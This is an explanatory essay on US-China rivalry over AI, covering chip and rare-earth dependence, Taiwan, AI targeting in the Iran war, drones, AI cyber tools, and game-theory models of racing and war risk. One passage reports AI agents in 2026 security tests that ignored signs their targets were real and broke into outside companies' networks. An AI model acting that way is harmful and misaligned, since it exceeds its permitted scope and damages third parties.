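China's strongest hold is on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use come from China. China's advantage lies mainly in refining the ores, which are not especially rare. Refining is polluting, and other countries were willing to leave it to China.

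In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers ran short, and Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory. The two governments then reached a deal under which China approved more exports and the United States lifted its recent limits on chip-design software.

China depends on foreign chips. It imported about $385 billion worth in 2024, more than it spent on imported crude oil. It also needs foreign machines and software to make its own chips. Both countries are trying to become less dependent on foreign supplies. The United States is paying for mines and refineries, and China is paying for its own chipmaking machines, but replacing either supply will take years. These efforts also weaken each country's leverage over the other, which gives both a reason to use it early.

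The most dangerous dependence is on Taiwan. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its factories are on the island, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese coast at the nearest point. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Department of War lists an invasion, missile and air strikes, and possibly a blockade among the options China is preparing.

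Any of these could stop TSMC's production. Its factories need imported fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and foreign engineers, so an invading army could not simply seize them and keep them running. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but far too few to replace the supply from Taiwan. A war would cut off most of the new chips for American data centres. That is a much greater risk than the United States ran when it bought memory chips from Japan.

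Some Taiwanese and American officials have called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", arguing that China would not attack a place whose factories it needs. The argument was stronger when Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips. In November 2024, under American orders, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys many simpler chips from Taiwan and would suffer badly in a war, but in AI the United States would now lose far more than China if Taiwan's factories stopped. This change may have little effect on Chinese decisions, since Beijing had claimed Taiwan for almost four decades before TSMC existed.

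Trade did not prevent war in 1914, when Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. The rare-earth dispute shows that dependence can lead governments to settle a quarrel over trade. It is much weaker evidence that dependence can lead them to settle a quarrel over territory, because a government may accept enormous economic losses for territory.

### Russia, Europe and other powers

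Russia remains a nuclear equal of the United States but has neither a frontier model nor an advanced chip industry. It matters to the AI contest mainly as China's partner. In July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers flew together near Alaska for the first time, and China supplies chips and other parts for Russian weapons. The Department of War believes the two countries distrust each other. Russia has been reluctant to hand over the aircraft engines that China wants, China has not sent Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine, and neither has promised to defend the other.

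America's partners matter most as suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies essential chemicals and equipment. Europe's best-known model developer, France's Mistral, is much smaller than the leading American laboratories. The Gulf states have money and energy for data centres but depend on others for the chips. India has huge numbers of engineers and users, and both American and Chinese companies want its market. None of these powers is close to leading in AI, though the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could each seriously damage one side's plans by refusing to sell.

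## What does advanced AI add to military power?

AI can strengthen armed forces in four main ways. It speeds up intelligence analysis and the choice of targets, guides cheap weapons when no human pilot can, finds weaknesses in computer systems, and may shorten weapons research. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have tested the first two. Having the best model probably matters more in cyber operations than in the other uses.

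### Faster analysis and targeting

Modern armed forces collect far more information than people can look at. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command (the headquarters for the Middle East) from 2016 to 2019, said his analysts often left much of it unused, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

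The main American tool is the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir that grew out of Project Maven. In a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The comparison probably overstates the software's benefit, because the 2003 staff were fighting a real war.

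Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher leaving a tunnel in Iran. In the past an analyst might have reached that picture hours later, or never. An image-recognition model can now check it within seconds and mark the vehicle. Maven puts the picture on a map beside other evidence, such as radio signals from the same valley and an older report of a missile unit nearby. A language model can then summarize all this. In the Iran war Maven used Anthropic's Claude to suggest targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*. (The Pentagon says it has since removed Claude from Maven, after a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use.)

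People are supposed to take over at this point. Analysts check that the vehicle is a launcher, planners estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, lawyers may review the proposed attack, and a commander approves or rejects it. A Central Command spokesman said AI screened data first, which left people free to verify it, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review.

AI can cut the analysis from hours to seconds, but the weapon still has to reach the target, so the total time falls much less unless an armed aircraft is already close. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 kilometres an hour and needs more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, by which time the targeted launcher may have fired and hidden. After the strike, analysts need new pictures to learn whether the weapon hit and whether the target was what they thought it was.

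American officials have published several figures about AI and the pace of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The figures in the table come from Task & Purpose, The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*.

| Official figure | Who gave it | Reason for caution |
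|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Central Command | Planners had probably chosen most of them before the war |
| More than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, using AI | The Pentagon's chief AI officer, in a sworn declaration | Does not show how many the military could have struck without AI |
| More than 5,000 targets in 10 days | Central Command | Counts targets struck, not targets destroyed |
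| More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Central Command | Leaves out how many were mistakes |
| Threat warnings reach cockpits in 2–3 seconds instead of 20–30 minutes | The head of Air Force Special Operations Command | A commander's estimate |

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the opening attack nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. But the US-led coalition dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq in roughly a month in 2003, without AI of this kind. That figure overstates the number of targets, since planners often aim several munitions at one building. Still, a large air campaign does not seem to require such AI. There is better evidence that AI allows fewer people to plan one.

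On the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that accounts of the strike attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's exact role is unknown.

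David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. If so, human approval did not prevent the mistake. At 1,000 targets a day, ten officers sharing the approvals equally would have about 14 minutes for each, and an officer who sees only an old picture of a building cannot work out what has changed since. People also make such errors without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often go unchallenged in war, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies the way the military already works.

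Early American use of Maven in Somalia gives little reason to expect that AI alone will protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found that civilian harm there increased after AI was introduced. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017 and the military carried out many more of them.

Fast targeting did not settle the Iran war either. O'Connor's sources say that by July Cooper had told the White House his forces had mostly run out of listed targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers trying to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

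### Cheap autonomous weapons

Drones changed the war in Ukraine mainly because they are cheap. A first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, costs a few hundred dollars and can destroy a tank worth millions. The Ukrainian defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million of them in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

AI can help a drone hit its target after the pilot loses contact with it. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and pilots, especially near the target. Developers have responded by adding a small onboard computer that uses AI to recognize the target and steer the drone for the last few hundred metres. Estimates from Ukraine suggest that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though they rely heavily on people who build or fly the drones. Russia also got around jamming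 without using AI, by flying drones that receive the pilot's commands through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind them.

Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how far claims and outside estimates can differ. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them close to the bases. Ukraine's security service claimed that the raid hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed roughly half of those. The security service also said that some drones continued on their own when they lost their signal. Human pilots flew most of the attack, and hiding the drones in trucks made it a surprise.

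Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed, needs even less intelligence because it flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. A Shahed costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million, so a defender using Patriots spends far more than the attacker even if it destroys every drone. The United States has copied the idea. During the Iran war, its forces used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, according to Mobility Engineering Technology. These drones closely resemble the Shahed and cost about $35,000 each.

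AI could make a bigger difference if one person could direct dozens of drones that divided targets among themselves. Ukrainian units have used software that lets a few drones coordinate an attack, but there is little public evidence of large swarms in combat. Defenders are also adapting. Ukraine now uses small interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, against Shahed attack drones.

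The analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that drones and AI are narrowing the American military advantage because smaller states can get both, whereas the United States once had long leads in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. The argument is convincing for drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. It notes that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

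Scharre's argument is weaker for AI that runs in data centres, where the United States has far more compute than its rivals. But that lead does little for small drones, which can't carry the racks of chips a frontier model needs. Their guidance software runs on cheap processors that almost any country can buy. Factories matter more than compute here, and China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the parts inside Ukrainian and Russian ones.

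### Cyber attack and defence

To break into a network, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software or steal a password, and then move from one machine to the next without the owner noticing. Using a flaw also requires an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw first and fix it on every affected machine. A model that is good at finding flaws can help either side.

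Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, is unusually good at both finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks, has used versions of it on what officials call an "experimental" basis. According to a New York Times report of August 2026, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the agency uses it to look for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials said that tests were under way to see whether Mythos could get into highly protected foreign networks, but they gave no results.

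Officials have made strong claims for the model. One former official, who had recently left the government, said giving it up would be "unilateral disarmament", and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared AI's abilities to "digital nuclear weapons". The former official was defending a tool that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic had put at risk. Ratcliffe's comparison is also inexact, because an enemy can block some cyberattacks by updating its software, which would not stop a missile. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version of the model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

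In the Volt Typhoon operation, Chinese hackers got into communications, energy, transport and water networks without an advanced AI model. American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had been inside some of these networks for at least five years. They mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools, so their activity looked like ordinary work. Because much of what they could reach had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the aim was disruption. China denies this.

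In the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign, Chinese hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected records of who had called whom, along with some calls and messages of political figures. They also reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

Both intrusions took skilled people a long time. AI agents could let the same number of people work on many more networks at once. Jen Easterly, who led America's cyber defence agency under Biden, told the New York Times that this potential makes the problem more urgent. Using access to a network for military effect is harder. To cause a blackout, an attacker needs to understand the equipment at a particular power company, and the company can often restore service by hand. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, it came back within hours.

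Chinese models are getting better at cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Within a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models, so the use of one is not evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

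Chinese officials are worried too. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

The balance between cyber attack and defence may depend more on who installs security fixes quickly than on the models. A large software company can scan its own code with the best model before anyone else gets access to that model, but a small water company may run 20-year-old control software that it cannot easily switch off to update. Volt Typhoon's targets included such companies.

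### Faster weapons research

The evidence is thinnest for faster weapons research. Engineers propose designs, simulate them, build the best ones and test them. AI can propose more designs, replace some slow simulations with quick approximations, and write software. Researchers at a small American drug company reported in 2022 that they had reversed the goal of a model built to avoid toxic molecules, and that it had suggested 40,000 possible poisons in less than six hours. They did not make or test any of them, which would have been the slow part.

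Advanced AI is most likely to produce large savings in software development. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35 fighters for a year because upgraded hardware and software were not ready. In a separate programme, American engineers tested AI that flew a modified F-16 in mock combat. They changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 flights in less than a year, which would be exceptionally fast for a standard fighter. AI that writes and checks code well could make this pace more common. A model that speeds up AI research would also indirectly improve targeting and cyber tools.

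Chinese military researchers have trained their own defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). This is good evidence that American AI is useful to them, but it does not show that it helped China field any weapon sooner.

AI cannot remove the need to test-fly a missile, measure how a new material ages, or build a factory. These requirements slow drone development less, because the hardware is simple and developers can test it in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian and Russian developers often change a drone's software within weeks of encountering a new form of jamming. AI that speeds up programming would help either side a good deal with that work, but much less with designing a submarine.

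### What China means by intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe three stages of military development. Mechanized forces fight with engines and armour. Informationized forces connect their sensors and weapons through networks. Intelligentized forces use AI throughout sensing, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2020 the Communist Party told the military to pursue all three stages together.

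Chinese strategists expect modern war to be a contest between systems, in which each side tries to blind and confuse the other's network of sensors and headquarters. This may be quicker than destroying every ship and tank. AI would help find the few radars, communications links and command posts that the rest of the network depends on, and direct attacks on them before the enemy could adjust. Some Chinese officers have written about a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to direct.

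American plans, including those for Maven, also aim to find and hit the enemy faster than it can respond. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China is trying to replace human decisions, citing weapons that would fire automatically when a sensor detects movement. Another retired officer pointed out to the same publication that a land mine already does something similar without AI. Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side can easily check what the other's software does.

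Purchasing records give a better idea of what Chinese units want. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months in which the military sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. The platform that carried them posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny fraction of the total. But most notices have nothing to do with AI, and the most sensitive purchases are probably secret.

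The Chinese state-owned arms company Norinco showed a vehicle, the P60, that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to a Reuters investigation published by the Taipei Times (2025). Party officials presented it as a sign of progress, but that does not prove it works in combat.

China's military also knows that general models have limits. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, concluded that the military and its suppliers were probably prioritizing models specialized for intelligence work. The military and its suppliers have very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones.

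The newest records come from the House committees' report of November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a 10 July notice requesting DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" at a cyber training ground. In January the military had looked for servers that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. A May document named four families of Chinese models and required them to work on a military network with no internet connection, which open-weight models can do. Another notice requested help with medical records. The committees identified no real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

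According to an annex to the report on Zhipu, people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees believed the bureau's work included intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits are suggestive because Zhipu makes some of the strongest open-weight models for cyber work, but they do not show that the company built anything for the military.

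China created the Cyberspace Force in 2024, when it broke up a larger organization that had combined cyber, space and information units. According to Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), the change could improve China's cyber operations by bringing together its specialists in offensive cyber and electronic warfare. *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* (He and Lin, 2025) reports that the force's communications units have worked in earthquake relief but not in war, and that official descriptions of the force did not match the equipment on display.

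### Is it a revolution?

The strongest claims for military AI assume that armed forces will adopt it quickly. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) treats the military contest as more about adoption than technology, which fits Ding and Dafoe's argument about electricity. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that a three-month US lead in models can disappear if China is better at using them. The Pentagon announced an ambitious AI strategy in January 2026, but the commentary argues that funding did not follow.

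The American military can put a new AI model on its networks much faster than it can change how people use it. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But the military still plans each day's air missions over a decades-old 72-hour cycle. CSET examined that cycle and the supply of ammunition to army units. It concluded that AI could speed up both, but that poor access to data was a bigger obstacle than the software. Much of the information is in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designed for itself.

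Combat data is even harder to get. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train models to recognize vehicles hidden by trees, smoke or camouflage. China has no comparable data of its own, but it may learn from Russia. Kempkey and colleagues write that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge.

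An enemy will also try to mislead the models. In 1999 Serbian forces in Kosovo put out fake tanks and guns, and NATO at first claimed to have hit many more vehicles than its investigators could later confirm. An analyst who is fooled by a decoy makes one mistake, but if a model misidentifies it, every headquarters that uses the model may make the same mistake at the same time. The enemy can then build more decoys of that type until someone notices the error.

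The models are not reliable enough for much of what enthusiasts want them to do. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and American models have done worse. During security tests in 2026, AI agents built by several leading developers broke into the systems of outside companies. In cases that Anthropic disclosed, the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. They discounted signs that the targets were real and carried on.

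These agents were skilled enough to break into real networks. The same mistake would be worse in a military exercise, where the target might be a copy of a Chinese power grid. The better an agent is at getting through networks, the more damage it could do if it reached the real grid and mistook it for the copy.

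## Why does a military rival raise the stakes?

A country that falls behind an economic rival loses sales and jobs, as the United States did when Japan took over the market for memory chips. If the rival is a military one, the country could also lose a war, or have to give way in a dispute because it expects to lose if the two sides fight. A government may therefore join a race against a military rival when it would have stayed out of the same race against an economic one.

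### A game with two states

A simple game with made-up numbers illustrates why. Two states each decide whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Racing lowers a state's payoff by C. A state that races alone also gains G, and the state it leaves behind loses L. If both race, neither gets ahead and each is worse off by C. The table shows the payoffs for one state, and the other state's are the same.

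| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −L |
| State races | G − C | −C |

Suppose the state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will race. If it races too, it can expect (1 − p)G − C, because it always pays the cost but gains only when the rival holds back. If it holds back, it can expect −pL. Racing is the better choice when

pL + (1 − p)G > C

Let C be 3 and G be 2, so that a lead costs more than it is worth. If the rival is economic and L is 2, the left side is always 2, so the state never races, even if it is certain that the rival will. If the rival is military and L is 10, the left side is 2 + 8p. This exceeds 3 when p is above 1/8, so the state should race even if it is 85 percent sure that its rival won't.

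In the military version, neither state wants a lead for its own sake, since racing alone would leave it at −1. Both would do best by holding back, and could do so safely if each were sure the other would too. But each knows that a small doubt is enough to make the other race, which gives it more reason to doubt, a problem known as the security dilemma. The larger the possible loss, L, the less doubt it takes to make a state race. When L is 22, a one-in-20 chance that the other will race is enough. If the benefits of a lead outweighed the drawbacks of racing, a state would race against a military rival even if it fully trusted that rival to hold back.

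The game omits that governments can race a little, watch each other and change their minds, and that private companies make most of the decisions about frontier models. Nobody knows the real value of L. The most serious omission is an accident that harms both sides, such as a loss of control over a powerful model. Suppose that if either state races, the risk of an accident lowers both states' expected payoffs by 5. A state then races only if p is above 6/13 (just under one half). Fear of an accident discourages racing, but it does so least when a state expects its rival to race, because the state then expects the accident whatever it does.

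In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game. The first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains more than the second, and both suffer if either has cut back on safety to go faster. A country that speeds up alone improves its chance of coming first. If that improvement outweighs the shared harm, each country speeds up whatever the other does. If the harm is greater, both can hold back, though they can also get stuck in a race that neither wants.

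Suppose that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that a country raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent if it speeds up while its rival does not. That extra chance is worth 20, so the countries can hold back only if each expects haste to cause more than 20 in damage. Military rivalry makes coming second worse, so the expected damage must be greater to keep the countries from racing.

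Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. An agreement to go slowly would therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seemed close.

### How enmity and information affect safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that are already racing to build the first powerful AI and must decide how careful to be. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

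The model also includes enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at

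s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Twice the enmity means half the safety, unless the teams are friendly enough to choose full safety anyway.

The next table uses the model's formulas to calculate the risk of disaster with two teams and a μ of 1.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% |
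| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% |

More enmity raises the risk in every row. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill. Once they know everyone's skill, the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows, and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. At maximum enmity, a team that is ahead by 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Having five teams also raises the risk, from 50 to 80 percent when the teams have no information and the enmity is 1.

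The United States and China are closer to the bottom row than the top one, since public tests show roughly how far apart their AI models are, and the gap is small. But the percentages are not forecasts. The model behind them assumes that every increase in safety slows a team down, whereas some safety work also improves performance, since a language model that ignores its instructions is a worse product and a worse weapon. The result on information is the less robust of the two because it depends on teams knowing exactly how much caution they can take without falling behind.

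The size of the lead plays a different role in Stafford and Trager's (2022) model, in which a laggard can agree not to pursue one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries. When the prize is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the lead is neither too large nor too small.

### Is this an arms race?

Paul Scharre thinks the competition in AI is not an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which identifies an arms race by the growth of military spending. Historically, that spending grew by an average of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon put about $5 billion into AI research in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put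 AI's share at roughly 1 percent and described the contest as a competition over adoption. CEPA adds that the leading AI companies are seeking profit and are not building weapons.

Scharre is right by Wallace's definition, because spending on that scale could not make a whole defence budget grow abnormally. But the definition fits AI badly. Battleships were easy to find in a naval budget, whereas private companies now pay for most of the data centres and models that armed forces later use. The estimate also dates from 2020, and Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in dual-use defence AI is accelerating around the world.

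Scharre thinks the competition can be dangerous even without an arms race. Two armies can make each other less secure by automating, even if neither spends much more. Whether the competition is called an arms race matters most to anyone using statistics about past arms races to predict what will happen with AI.

Those statistics are less clear than the best-known one suggests. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics pointed out that Wallace counted each pair of states separately, so the two world wars supplied many of the cases, and that his method could count an arms race when only one side was arming quickly. When Paul Diehl corrected for both problems in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up by both sides led to war, and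 ten of the 13 wars had begun without such a build-up. Susan Sample later did find a link between arms build-ups and war among major powers before 1945, but not afterwards, and nuclear weapons may explain the change.

The link between rivalry and war is stronger. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Diehl and Gary Goertz counted 63 enduring rivalries since 1816, meaning pairs of states that had at least six military disputes over 20 years or more. About 59 percent of these rivalries included a war, compared with about 16 percent of isolated conflicts. William Thompson instead defined rivals as states whose governments saw each other as threatening competitors. In 2001 he reported that such rivals had fought on opposite sides in 58 of 75 wars.

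Part of this result comes from the definitions, since two states that keep having military disputes have more chances to go to war, and historians may recognize a rivalry more easily when they know it ended in war. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than 40 years without a direct war. The figures support treating a military rival differently from a commercial one, but we cannot use them to estimate how much an AI race would add to the danger.

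### War out of fear of a coming power shift

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state could try to avert war by promising not to use its future strength, but it has no way to make the promise binding. German leaders reasoned this way about the Russian army in July 1914.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race to superintelligence could produce the same fear. If one country's models began to improve themselves very quickly, its rival might believe it had only a short time to act. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. It might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

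They also give reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. The history of nuclear programmes supports the last point. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but did not attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran could strike back with a nuclear weapon.

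An AI programme would also be a difficult target. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. An air force can see a reactor before it starts up, but a model may become dangerous without any visible change to the data centre.

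Smaller attacks are easier to imagine. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists hacking, sabotage and the assassination of researchers among the possible methods. Some of these require few resources, so an attacker may try them even if success is unlikely. Smaller attacks are also easier to deny, but a government that loses a data centre to an unexplained fire may still blame its rival and retaliate on weak evidence.

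The laggard could also steal the leader's work instead of attacking it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. It would then have little reason to bomb the laboratories it was spying on. Rendall and colleagues also note that, on some accounts, espionage would make any lead short-lived. There is evidence for this view. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, cites RAND's judgement that the leading companies are years away from being able to reliably protect themselves against the most capable state hackers.

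Espionage erodes some leads more than others. Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb sooner, but Soviet industry still had to make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's parameters needs chips to run it, and China has far fewer of them than the United States. If models were improving every few weeks, a stolen copy would be out of date almost immediately. Espionage therefore gives the country that is behind a good reason to wait while progress is steady, but much less reason during a burst of self-improvement, when it would be most tempted to attack.

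A war might still begin over something other than AI. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips come from the island. If either government believed the balance of power was about to shift, it would be less willing to let the next crisis pass.

### Less time to decide in a crisis

In 1962 Kennedy had six days to discuss the missiles in Cuba in secret before announcing a blockade. Several of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the missiles. Military AI could shorten the time leaders have to deliberate, and competition gives each side a reason to allow that.

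Scharre explains that people and machines together usually make better decisions than machines alone, but machines alone are faster. If one army lets its software decide, its rival may therefore have to do the same to keep up, even if the software's decisions are worse. Both end up with less control, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Warships already use automatic defences against missiles because a crew cannot react in time. The risk grows if armed forces extend that automation from defending one ship to running a whole campaign.

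Stock markets have had a similar problem. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another, and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Brundage calls the military equivalent a "flash war", in which automated systems do serious damage before people understand what is happening. Regulators now stop trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to stop two armies. American exchanges also cancelled bad trades that evening, which has no equivalent in war.

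None of the Cold War's proxy conflicts turned into a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, though American and Chinese troops did fight each other in Korea. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to direct communication, hours to decide, an understanding of where the nuclear limits lay, and the superpowers' loose control over the forces they backed. A superpower could deny responsibility for what its partner had done, or restrain the partner before the other side responded. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could weaken several of these safeguards. There are also more conflicts that could escalate. Researchers counted 61 involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

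Short warning times were dangerous even without modern AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. An automated system that accepted the satellite data without question would have reported an attack.

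Mueller assumes that wars do not start by accident, and considers the historical evidence strong. Even after a deadly mistake, leaders generally have to choose to fight. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and Iran did not go to war with the United States over it. This is a good reason to doubt that a clash between two drones would automatically become a war, but it is less reassuring if a leader has to decide within ten minutes, using an AI summary that nobody has time to check.

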